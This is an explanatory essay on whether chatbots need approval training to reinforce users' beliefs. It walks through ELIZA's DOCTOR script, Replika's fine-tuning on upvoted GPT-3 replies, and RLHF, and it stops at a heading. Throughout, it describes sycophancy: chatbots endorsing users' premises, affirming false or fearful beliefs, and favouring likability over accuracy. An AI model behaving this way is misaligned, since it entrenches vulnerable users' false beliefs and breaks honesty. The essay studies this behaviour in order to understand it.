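# Delusion and attachment in early chatbot cases, and whether training on approval was needed

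## How can a chatbot reinforce a belief, and where can approval enter?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in writing. Some users have treated chatbots as more than programs since the first famous one, ELIZA, appeared in 1966. Four early cases are often cited. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA as a simple text-matching script and found that people who typed to it credited it with understanding. Some users of Replika, a companion app that opened to the public in 2017, fell in love with their chatbots, and one man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 after telling his Replika that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II and getting encouraging replies. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In 2023, a Belgian widow told reporters that her husband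 had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai.

Since 2022 the companies behind the best-known chatbots have trained them on human approval. People compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more common. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, concluded that people's preferences probably account for part of AI assistants' readiness to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. The four early chatbots seem to have come before that training or gone without it. If so, a chatbot can strengthen a belief without being trained on approval. But approval can influence a chatbot in more ways than the usual account allows, so whether these cases show this depends on how each product chose its replies.

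### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Most recent chatbots run on a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Engineers train the network on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the real next token gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chatbot's model receives the whole conversation so far at every turn, so whatever the user typed an hour ago is part of what the next reply has to fit.

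Base models are awkward in conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues into online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers continue the same kind of training, but only on example texts or replies that somebody has chosen, and the model learns to imitate them.

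So far nobody has had to say which reply they liked better. Preference training starts there: it is any training that makes replies people rated or chose more likely. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and the modern version began with video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that would predict those choices:

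P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores mean that people are expected to pick each option half the time, and a one-point lead for A means that they are expected to pick A about 73 percent of the time. The program then trained to earn high scores. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, and OpenAI turned it into a product with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked the models' outputs, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to favour replies that the reward model scored highly. On January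 27, 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that these models were now the default for the company's paying developers. ChatGPT followed in November, and OpenAI (2022) said it was trained with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

This approval came from paid raters, who judged answers to other people's requests. But when an app collects ratings from its own users, the person rating a reply is the same person the reply flatters.

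A reward model can also influence which reply a user sees without further training of the chatbot, so the language model's weights stay the same. In best-of-N selection, the program generates N candidate replies and shows the one that the reward model scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tried this on summaries as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning.

### What counts as sycophancy

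Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated view or self-image regardless of its truth or merit. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 discussion by Ajeya Cotra, who worried about systems that do whatever makes people happy in the short term. It then turns to Sharma and colleagues, whose description of sycophancy as favoring answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones became a popular definition.

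Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) treats a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description; the reply moves towards that cue; and doing so makes the reply a worse guide to the truth. By this test, a reply can be kind to a frightened person without being sycophantic, provided it doesn't confirm the fear. The paper also identifies a form of sycophancy that matters a good deal for the early cases, premise endorsement, in which a reply proceeds as though the user were right without ever saying so.

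Dohnány and colleagues add in their glossary that sycophancy likely emerges from training on human feedback. That may be true of current models, but it doesn't belong in a definition if the question is whether the same behaviour occurs without that training.

### Mind, attachment and delusion

A chatbot reinforces a belief when its replies leave the user more convinced of it than before. Accounts of the early cases often conflate this with three other outcomes, which also differ from one another.

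Attribution of mind is treating a program as if it understood, felt or was conscious. It can be a passing habit of speech or a considered philosophical position, and it need not be a delusion. Attachment is an emotional bond in which the user relies on the chatbot, looks forward to using it, and would feel its loss. People can be attached to something they know is software. Delusion is a clinical term for a fixed false belief that a person holds despite strong evidence against it, and calling someone deluded requires a clinical or judicial finding. The belief may have nothing to do with chatbots, so a man who considers his chatbot a mere tool can still become more convinced, after using it, that the police are following him.

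Some evidence suggests that delusion and attachment are separable. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of a general-knowledge task in which users' view of a chatbot as intelligent predicted shifts in their beliefs better than their view of it as conscious. They still suspect that each outcome reinforces the other, because a user who trusts and depends on a chatbot may find its replies harder to doubt, but they concede that direct evidence is limited. They propose separate questions for clinicians to ask about the two: whether the patient sees the chatbot as a tool or a companion, whether the patient could live without it, and whether it has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned.

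### Five ways to get an agreeable reply

Suppose a user types, "I think my neighbours are keeping a record of when I come home," and offers no evidence. A sensible reply would ask what prompted the thought, or mention that neighbours notice comings and goings without writing them down. A reply that assumes the record exists could arise in five ways.

A programmer may have written the reinforcement into the program. A script can contain a rule that rephrases the rest of any sentence beginning "I think" and asks for more. If a user writes, "I think my neighbours are keeping a record of when I come home," the program asks to hear more about the neighbours who are keeping the record. That reply is more or less premise endorsement, and nobody's approval played any part in producing it. The rule would produce the same kind of reply if the user thought the neighbours were planning a birthday party.

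A language model can reinforce a belief by imitation. The line about the neighbours might open a thriller, or a post on a forum for people who believe they are under surveillance, and in that kind of writing the next speaker tends to go along. Earlier messages add to the effect, because after an hour of talk about hidden cameras, a remark about coincidence no longer fits the conversation. Such context has a strong effect on current models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. That figure does not separate imitation from whatever else those models had learned.

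Supervised fine-tuning is also imitation, but approval can enter through the choice of replies to imitate. Engineers sometimes choose them by their reward-model scores, a procedure Lambert describes as rejection sampling. The result is then preference training, even if the company doesn't call it that.

Ranking is the third route. Suppose 30 percent of a base model's replies to the message about the neighbours agree with the user (an invented figure). The program generates four drafts and shows the one with the highest predicted rating. If the scoring model always puts agreement first, the user sees an agreeing reply unless all four drafts disagree, so the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. With sixteen drafts, it passes 99 percent. Real scoring models favour agreement much less consistently, but selection can still be an effective substitute for training. In *WebGPT* (2021),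 a project on answering questions with a web browser, people preferred the best of 64 drafts to the unranked model's answer 68 percent of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, they preferred its answer to the unranked model's 58 percent of the time. These figures measure the general quality of answers, not agreement, but they show how much ranking can change replies without changing the model's weights.

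RLHF moves the weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write its idealised result as

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the reply's reward, β is how hard the training pushes, and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Let agreeing replies score two points above the rest, with β at 1. The odds of agreement, 3 to 7 at the outset, grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the chance of an agreeable reply comes to 76 percent again. This time there is no ranking step for anyone to find. The agreement is in the first draft, for every user who sends the message.

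Finally, the user can choose between replies. Someone who dislikes a cautious answer about the neighbours can regenerate it. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of agreeing and the user gives up after four, the chance of ending with agreement is again 76 percent, because this is best-of-four with the user in place of the scoring model. Users also select less deliberately, with a similar effect, when they quote back the half-sentence that fits, reword the question or forget the caveats. What the user keeps stays in the conversation and shapes the next reply, which may strengthen the belief further. This cycle is a belief loop, and it can run without the company recording anything.

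An approval signal is any record of users' liking or continued use (upvotes, ratings, retries, longer chats) that shapes which replies the chatbot gives. Lambert mentions re-rolled answers and closed tabs as feedback that developers could use for tuning. If the company records a retry and uses it this way, one person's selection can affect the ranking or the weights used for everyone else.

### Necessary causes and contributing ones

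A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that approval training is necessary for a chatbot to reinforce a belief, but finding one is harder than it sounds. The case must involve a belief that grew firmer, replies that helped strengthen it, and a system with no approval signal anywhere, whether in the weights, in a ranking step or in the selection of training examples. If a chatbot reinforced a belief without ever going through RLHF, but ranked its drafts by users' ratings, that would show only that RLHF is unnecessary. Some other form of optimising for approval might still be needed.

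None of this refutes the claim that approval training makes reinforcement more common or more severe. Some people who never smoked get lung cancer. Their cases show that smoking is not necessary for the disease, but however many there are, they can't show how much of it smoking causes. Measuring the effect of approval training likewise requires a comparison, such as the same model before and after preference training, or the rate of trouble among users of chatbots with and without it. Four cases from four different products don't provide that comparison, and nobody has counted the people who used the same chatbots and came to no harm.

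In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the shift that RLHF produces scales with the base model's chance of agreeing multiplied by its chance of not agreeing. If a model never agreed with a false belief, RLHF would have nothing to amplify. So if RLHF amplifies agreement, we should expect some agreement before it, and a genuine early case without any approval signal would be consistent with that view.

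## Why did people attribute understanding to ELIZA, a program that learned nothing?

ELIZA is the easiest of the four early chatbots to check for an approval signal, because its author published its rules. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the program in ten pages, including the full text of DOCTOR, the script that made it respond like a psychotherapist. He wanted to spoil the magic. A reader who saw how the program worked would, he hoped, move it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. He took the name from Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess. (The Chai character in the Belgian case, also named Eliza, is an unrelated program.)

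### How the program made a reply

The user typed a message on a typewriter connected to a shared IBM computer at MIT and pressed the carriage return twice. ELIZA's reply then came out on the same typewriter. All the English was in the script, a body of data separate from the program, so the same program could converse in German or Welsh with another script.

A script is mostly a list of keywords, each of which can have a rank. Most keywords also have decomposition rules, which cut up a sentence containing the word, and reassembly rules, which build a reply from the pieces. A line from the paper's sample conversation shows how these work: "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

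ELIZA scans the line "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" from left to right. At a comma or full stop, the program deletes everything before the mark if it has found no keyword yet, and everything after the mark if it has. "Well" is not a keyword, so ELIZA deletes it at the comma. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the script changes it to "your". The script also changes "me" to "you", but has no further rules for that word. This leaves "your boyfriend made you come here", with "my" as the only keyword. If there had been several, ELIZA would have started with the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody particular in mind.

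DOCTOR's first decomposition rule for "my" looks for "your" with a family word such as "mother" or "brother" somewhere after it. "Boyfriend" is not on the list, so the rule fails and ELIZA tries the second:

(0 YOUR 0)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The rule cuts the sentence into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here". The first reassembly rule that goes with it is

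(YOUR 3)

which means the word "your" followed by the third part. ELIZA types, "Your boyfriend made you come here."

The next time this decomposition rule matches a sentence, ELIZA uses the next reassembly rule on the list, which begins "Why do you say your". After the last rule, it returns to the first. This keeps the program from repeating itself too soon.

"My" has a second function in DOCTOR. Whenever it is the highest-ranked keyword, the program picks one of four extra rules at random, uses it to make another sentence from the user's line, and stores that sentence in a queue. Twelve messages after ELIZA stores a sentence about her boyfriend, the user, who has been talking about her father, types only "Bullies." That message contains no keyword, so ELIZA takes the oldest sentence from the queue and asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. It would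 have asked the same question if she had typed "Tuesday". The exchange is the most impressive moment in the conversation, and it looks as if a therapist has connected a frightening father with a domineering boyfriend.

ELIZA uses the queue only when a counter is in the right position and something is stored. Otherwise it gives one of four stock remarks, such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you".

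Weizenbaum published the script but not the program's code, and for about fifty years hardly anyone saw the original. Most people who thought they had used ELIZA had used a copy, usually descended from Bernie Cosell's Lisp version or from a BASIC version that Jeff Shrager published in a magazine in 1977. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, recount how Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. The team got it running on an emulated IBM 7094 in December 2024, after correcting a one-character error in the supporting code. The program itself is 411 lines long, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*.

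The printout corrects the record in small ways. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) found that ELIZA treats "but" as a break in the sentence, like a comma, and that the code reveals how the counter works. They count at least five versions of ELIZA between 1965 and 1968 or later, and several scripts besides DOCTOR, including one for teaching arithmetic. The recovered code is simpler than the program in the 1966 paper, and the code of the later, more elaborate versions is still missing. The evidence that ELIZA learned nothing therefore consists of the 1966 paper and one early printout, which is enough for the version that made the program famous.

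### What the rules did to a belief

Suppose a user types "I think my neighbours are keeping a record of when I come home." DOCTOR has rules for "I", but "my" has higher priority, so the program changes "my" to "your" and splits the sentence there. The reassembly rule drops the first part, and ELIZA prints "Your neighbours are keeping a record of when you come home." Without "I think", the user sees his suspicion stated as fact. The sentence that goes into the queue may be worse, because one of the four rules for making it begins "Let's discuss further why your". Some minutes later, ELIZA could print a request to discuss why the neighbours are keeping the record. This is premise endorsement, even though the program has no representation of neighbours or records.

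ELIZA's comma rule can also discard a user's doubts. If a user types "My neighbours are watching me, though I could be imagining it", ELIZA keeps only the part before the comma.

But DOCTOR casts doubt on other wordings. "I think I am being watched" contains no "my", and the first reply to it is "Do you really think so". If the user types it again, the reply is "But you are not sure you are being watched". "Everybody is watching me" gets "Really, everybody", and the next time "Surely not everybody". Whether a frightened person received confirmation or doubt would depend on whether the sentence contained "my". ELIZA could therefore endorse a false belief, but it was not sycophantic, because it had no steady tendency to do so.

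ELIZA could not learn from a user's approval. It kept only its place in each list of replies and a queue of material saved from what the user had typed. It matched praise against its rules like any other text. Under the DOCTOR script, the first reply to "Thank you, that helped" is "We were discussing you, not me".

People could change the script, though, by typing "EDIT", and Weizenbaum advised starting with a modest script and expanding it with experience. He may well have kept the lines visitors liked best, which would be a weak, manual form of selection by approval. But his paper gives no evidence that he did this, and it couldn't have happened during a conversation. He hoped that a future ELIZA would learn something from each person it talked to, which suggests that the existing one didn't.

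Users could also select replies, in a limited way. ELIZA rotated through its replies, so anyone who disliked an answer could type the same sentence again and get the next one.

### Why a therapist

Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which one party can know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. He chose the therapy developed by the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the therapist gives little advice and mostly reflects the client's own words. Weizenbaum pointed out that if you tell a psychiatrist you went for a long boat ride and he says, "Tell me about boats," you assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

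Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding comes from this assumption. It lets speakers go on feeling heard, and Weizenbaum thought that they then protect the feeling by crediting their partner with knowledge, insight and an ability to reason. They take a stock remark for patience and an abrupt return to the boyfriend for technique. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), a study of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's work on early chatbots, adds that people expect a therapist to ask questions, avoid answering them and reveal nothing personal, though the same behaviour from a friend would soon cause trouble.

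Weizenbaum also found that ELIZA performed best when he first told people to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so part of the effect came from what people were told before the conversation began.

### How often people took it for a person

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many there were, how long they had used it, or whether he convinced them.

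The best figures on how often people mistake ELIZA for a human come from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a computer system, and then said which was the person. The experiment included ELIZA partly to check that participants could recognise a weak system. Participants picked ELIZA over the real human in 23 percent of games. The rate was 18.3 percent among undergraduates and 27.4 percent among people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Their earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), found a similar rate for ELIZA, 22 percent, slightly above the best result for GPT-3.5.

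ELIZA's score of 23 percent doesn't show that it convinced anyone. A participant who couldn't tell ELIZA from the human would pick ELIZA half the time, so the score would be the same if 46 percent of participants had guessed and the rest had seen through it.

UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 21 percent, while GPT-4.5 scored 36 percent without instructions to adopt a humanlike persona and 73 percent with them. So the same trained model could seem much more or less human depending on its role, as Weizenbaum had found when he gave ELIZA the role of a therapist. But passing for a person is different from seeming to understand someone who knows they're talking to a program, as the woman in the most famous story about ELIZA did.

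### The secretary

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, one day asked to try it. She typed a few sentences while he looked on, then turned round and asked him to leave the room. He told the story again in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He gave a slightly different version in a later recording broadcast by the radio programme 99% Invisible, saying that he invited her to his office, sat her at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder, and that she sent him out after two or three exchanges.

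Weizenbaum is the only witness. Rebecca Roach, in The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*, asks why we never hear from the woman herself. In all three versions, she had used ELIZA for a few minutes at most when she spoke. None of them gives how long she went on afterwards or what she typed.

She may have asked for privacy because she was about to type something personal and her employer was reading it. That is a simpler explanation than the usual one, that she felt the program understood her. People also want privacy for a diary, without thinking the diary understands them. Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that the privacy of talking to a machine may have been part of ELIZA's appeal. The story is decent evidence that she wanted to confide in a program she knew to be a program, but very little evidence of what she thought it was doing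 with her words.

Later writers have often merged the secretary with the "young lady" who complains about her boyfriend in the printed conversation. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, separate the two, though their team once wondered whether either woman had existed or both were composites. They also found that the conversation changed before publication. In a version from March 1965, the user says "He's right" where the published text has "It's true", and the user's mother, who is important in the published text, doesn't appear. Weizenbaum probably assembled the published conversation from several sessions. One informant, who worked with him in the 1980s, told the team that the secretary really was the young lady. In August 2024, Berry and Ciston added that they believed they knew the secretary's name, but they did not publish it.

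Retelling has also exaggerated how long people talked to ELIZA. On 99% Invisible, the writer Brian Christian, who wasn't there, describes people having really long, soul-baring conversations with it. Weizenbaum himself called them "extremely short exposures", and their shortness startled him.

### The psychiatrists

Weizenbaum was also disturbed by how professionals reacted. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he called most of the psychiatrists who approached him "instant converts" and recalled that many in the Cambridge area kept urging him to develop ELIZA for clinical use. He made an exception for Gardner Quarton's group at Massachusetts General Hospital, which was cautious about the idea and helped him hold off the others.

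Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford and a former collaborator of Weizenbaum's, wanted to use programs like ELIZA for actual therapy, and he and his colleagues were publishing on the subject by 1966. According to 99% Invisible, he had worked in a large, underfunded state hospital where a patient might see a therapist once a month, and a program could at least be available. Supporters also thought patients might be franker with a machine. Colby told those who believed therapy needs a living person in the room that this was an opinion, not a fact.

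Colby's argument was that ELIZA could be useful, which does not require it to understand anything. A self-help book can also do some good without understanding its reader. Someone who knew exactly how the program worked could make the same argument, so Colby's position is weak evidence that he attributed a mind to it, although he did once tell an interviewer that the machine would sympathise with a depressed patient just as he would.

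Weizenbaum's objection was largely moral. He thought that work requiring compassion should not be automated, and he attacked Colby for it at professional meetings. Better results from computer therapy would not have changed his mind, because he thought the patient would still be confiding in something that had no compassion.

### A counsellor who answered at random

By then Garfinkel had shown that people can find meaning in replies unrelated to what they said. He ran the first of his yes/no experiments in 1946. The best-known version dates from the late 1950s and appeared in his 1967 book, *Studies in Ethnomethodology*. Eisenmann and colleagues describe the set-up.

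Garfinkel told students that they were helping to explore alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student spoke through a microphone to a supposed counsellor and asked yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. After each answer, the student reflected on it with the microphone off. The students didn't know that the answers were random.

They heard the answers as advice. They often said they saw at once what the counsellor meant, though he had said only one word. When an answer puzzled them, they looked for its meaning, sometimes by asking another question. They also reinterpreted earlier answers in light of later ones. Suppose a student asks whether to give up his course and hears "no", then asks whether his father would forgive him for giving it up and hears "yes". The answers seem to conflict until he decides that the counsellor wants him to wait a year. Garfinkel found that this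 effort tended to leave people more satisfied with the conversation.

Garfinkel's counsellor study is in one respect stronger evidence than anything from ELIZA. DOCTOR at least picks up the user's words, whereas the counsellor's answers had nothing to do with the questions, so any relevance came from the students. But the study is also weaker evidence, because the students had been told that a counsellor was answering and had no reason to doubt it. Crediting a person with attention he wasn't paying is a much smaller mistake than crediting a script with a mind. Garfinkel was also studying how people make sense of answers, and he did not measure whether anyone's beliefs had grown firmer by the end.

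The experiment widens the idea of user selection to include choosing what a reply means. Garfinkel's students could not pick the replies they liked, but they could interpret the ones they got, and a bare "no" fits many beliefs. A user can therefore come away feeling that a chatbot agreed with them even when it did not.

ELIZA offered Garfinkel the same situation, with the advantage that an observer could look up exactly what the machine was doing. He discussed the program at Harvard in 1967 and 1968 with Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, all collaborators of Weizenbaum's. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he compared ELIZA to one violinist in a duet, whose part makes no sense until the other violinist, the user, plays.

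Back at UCLA in early 1969, Garfinkel and a student, William Korn, wrote conversational scripts for LYRIC, a program built to teach physics and mathematics. Fifteen runs survive in his archive. In one, Garfinkel stalled by typing "Uh", "Well", rows of dots, and remarks about still trying to think of what to say. LYRIC answered "Well" with "I understand perfectly. Tell me more." It then asked whether he had always felt that way, and the run ended with the words "Machine down". Korn typed in the lyrics of the Beatles' "Happiness Is a Warm Gun" until the program announced that it had to return control to its supervisor. Garfinkel and Korn also wrote two scripts that randomised the replies. They wanted the conversation to fail so they could see what a user normally does to keep it going. The work seems to have ended when a grant application failed. These runs show that a program can claim to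 understand a user who has said almost nothing, but the users were two experimenters trying to break it, so the runs aren't evidence of what anyone else would have believed.

### Was it delusion?

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers still quote the remark as though it were a finding, but he was a computer scientist who reported no diagnosis and followed nobody up. A clinical delusion also has to persist despite strong evidence against it, and his stories rarely describe anyone facing such evidence. The secretary knew from the start that she was using a program. The closest cases to delusion are the subjects who were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, but we have only one sentence about them.

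Weizenbaum's earlier account, in his 1966 paper, describes something milder. He argued that speakers excuse a partner's odd replies only up to a point. When the excuses pile up and begin to contradict each other, the whole impression can collapse, and the speaker decides that the partner wasn't so clever after all, as people do when they correct an ordinary mistake.

People now usually call this mistake the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described it as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols put together by computers. The term fits the evidence better than "delusional thinking" because it covers a passing impression in someone who knows what the program is.

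Garfinkel's work suggests that even calling this a "mistake" may be too harsh. Eisenmann and colleagues argue from his notes that a conversation with ELIZA looks delusional only to someone reading the printout afterwards. The person at the keyboard was doing what everyone does in conversation, treating each reply as a response and working out what it meant, and the meaning they made this way was real. Eisenmann and colleagues recall a 1964 meeting where the sociologist Erving Goffman said witches are obviously not real and sociologists should use arguments to correct people who believe in them. Garfinkel replied that a sociologist had "better believe in witches", because the job was to explain how people make witches real for one another.

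Garfinkel's approach explains well why talking to ELIZA felt worthwhile. But it can't settle whether a chatbot has misled someone, because Goffman was right that this requires saying what is true. A user may find real meaning in ELIZA's question about her boyfriend and still be wrong to think that the program saw a connection.

In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, not to invent the chatbot. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed making ELIZA's replies worse in controlled steps to find the point at which people stop believing in it. He also asked what users come to believe about ELIZA when they know it is a machine. Shrager writes that the hospital group did some research of this kind before Cosell's copy spread and people began to treat ELIZA as artificial intelligence.

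Without those experiments, ELIZA is a sound counterexample to the fairly modest claim that a program must be trained on approval before people will confide in it or credit it with understanding. It does not refute the stronger claim that a chatbot needs such training to entrench a false belief about the world. ELIZA's rules could have turned a suspicion about the neighbours into a statement of fact, but none of these accounts describes a user who brought such a suspicion to the program and left surer of it. The contacts they describe were short, and ELIZA kept almost nothing of what its users told it, which would have limited any feedback loop between a user's beliefs and the program's replies.

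## Was Replika trained on its users' approval, and what did they come to feel and believe?

Replika gave people far more time to form a bond than ELIZA did. In two February 2023 interviews for The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, Kuyda, Replika's founder, said that people who used the app on a given day sent it an average of 100 messages each. The median was lower, because some sent thousands. She wasn't proud of the figure. Her team had made each Replika grow "tired" after 50 messages, though users could keep going.

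The app also lets users give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Whether Replika was trained on its users' approval depends on how the company used those votes, and that use changed over the years.

### Scripts and stored replies

Kuyda's team had seen people warm to very simple software before Replika existed. They once took a prototype of a bank's chatbot to small Russian towns, where a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and told them no one talked to her that way. Kuyda decided that such a product depended on human vulnerability at least as much as on technology.

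The first Replika was not much more advanced. Kuyda estimated that scripts and retrieval made up about 90 percent of it in the early days. A script is a conversation that a writer has planned in advance. In retrieval, a model picks a reply from a stock of perhaps 100,000 finished ones. If a user writes that she has had an awful day, the model scores the stored replies by how well they would follow her message and picks something like "I'm sorry, what happened?" The other 10 percent came from a sequence-to-sequence network, an early kind of text generator that reads a message and writes an answer word by word. Kuyda recalled that the network's output might as well have been random, but she said people loved the app anyway.

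Retrieval resembles best-of-N selection with a very large N, except that people wrote the candidates beforehand. Approval can affect which reply is chosen, depending on how the ranking model was trained. A model trained on thumbs up selects for approval, while one trained on ordinary conversations imitates them by picking the reply that tends to follow a given message. Kuyda didn't say which kind Replika used. The company's early slides do give likes and dislikes as the measure of quality, which is already a weak approval signal, because engineers who compare two versions of a product by likes will keep the one that gets more. The slides also describe training against echoing the user, ELIZA's main technique.

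### From GPT-3 to upvoted replies

In 2020 the company joined the test of a new OpenAI service that let other firms send text to GPT-3, then a base model, and receive a continuation. Denis Fedorenko of Replika described this in slides for a talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API и что из этого вышло* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API and what came of it"). To get conversation out of GPT-3, his team sent it a text that introduced a dialogue between two people, gave a few labelled lines, and stopped after the next speaker's label, so that the natural continuation was that speaker's reply. A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, in *using GPT-3?*, cited Kuyda as saying that GPT-3 supplied one response in five.

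Replika's users had not influenced GPT-3's weights at this point. But they were voting on the model's replies, and the company kept both the replies and the votes.

Fedorenko thought the replies were excellent, but the company had to pay for them, had to follow OpenAI's terms of use, and couldn't experiment on the model itself. So his team took GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that anyone could download, and fine-tuned it on Twitter conversations. They evaluated it offline by measuring how much probability it assigned to the replies it was supposed to produce, and with real users by measuring the share of votes that were upvotes.

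To raise the share of upvotes, the company fine-tuned GPT-2 on the GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted, first using a version with 774 million parameters and then one with 1.5 billion. Fedorenko concluded that the company now had a better conversational model than the GPT-3 model it had been renting. He judged the models by their share of upvotes, so his conclusion means that users liked the new one more.

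Because users' votes chose the examples, this fine-tuning was also preference training. If the model learns to reproduce its examples faithfully, the effect is

new probability of a reply = old probability × chance of an upvote / Z

where the old probability is GPT-3's and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the idealised result for RLHF that Shapira and colleagues gave, with the chance of an upvote in place of the exponential term. Suppose that 30 percent of replies to some message agree with the user, that agreeing replies earn an upvote 90 percent of the time, and that other replies earn one 60 percent of the time (all invented figures). Agreeing replies then make up 39 percent of the training examples. If the company collects votes on the new model's replies and trains again, the figure rises to 49 percent, and after a third round to 59 percent. Fedorenko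 describes only one such round, though he ends by promising to keep improving the model in response to users' requests. How much more often Replika's users really upvoted agreement is unknown, so the size of the true shift is too.

Votes may also have affected which reply the user saw. The system had to handle 200 requests a second and generate ten candidate replies for each, though the engineers varied the number of candidates with the load. Fedorenko doesn't explain how the system chose among them. If it used a model that predicted upvotes, as Chai used a reward model to predict its own users' responses, then approval shaped both the candidates and the choice among them.

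To save resources, Fedorenko's team capped the length of the model's input and output, and found that 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, was enough. This matters for belief loops because a model with so short an input responds to little beyond the last few messages, unless another part of the app supplies older information.

The slides are undated, but they mention that OpenAI opened its service to everyone in 2021. LifeArchitect.ai's *Replika* lists the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 as the app's model in February 2022. The change therefore came by early 2022, probably during 2021.

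### What the votes did to the replies

When her interviewer, Nathan Labenz, remarked that Replika's answers were very brief, Kuyda attributed this mostly to "training on our own users' feedback a little bit too much". Users liked short, sweet messages, so the model had learned to write them.

Replika's *Creating a safe Replika experience* later warned of a more serious problem, that votes can lead a model to put likability ahead of accuracy. When users upvote replies that agree with them, the model learns from this and may start agreeing too much, even with controversial statements that a user makes in anger or to provoke it. The post is undated but most likely from early 2023. It mentions ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, and it describes a move to larger models and a fuller form of RLHF as plans, as Kuyda did in February 2023.

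The admission deserves some weight because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. But it includes no figures, and the same post gives other reasons for excessive agreement. Replika's developers had designed the language model to align with the user, and it also took messages at face value. If someone typed "I'm not good enough", Replika might agree. Hardly anyone would upvote that reply, so the model probably didn't learn it from votes. It seems more likely that the model was simply continuing the user's line of thought.

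Replika used preference training by 2022 at the latest, so cases from after it began cannot show what a chatbot does without it. Cases from 2017 to 2020 come closer, because the text generators of that period were probably not trained on votes. But the company was already judging quality by likes, and the ranking model may have been trained on them, so no year can be shown to be free of approval signals. The early preference training was not full RLHF, which Replika was still building in early 2023. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data in 2025, by contrast, was for a model that had already been through RLHF. Replika rebuilt the whole platform in 2026, so the current app may work quite differently.

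### Comfort and company

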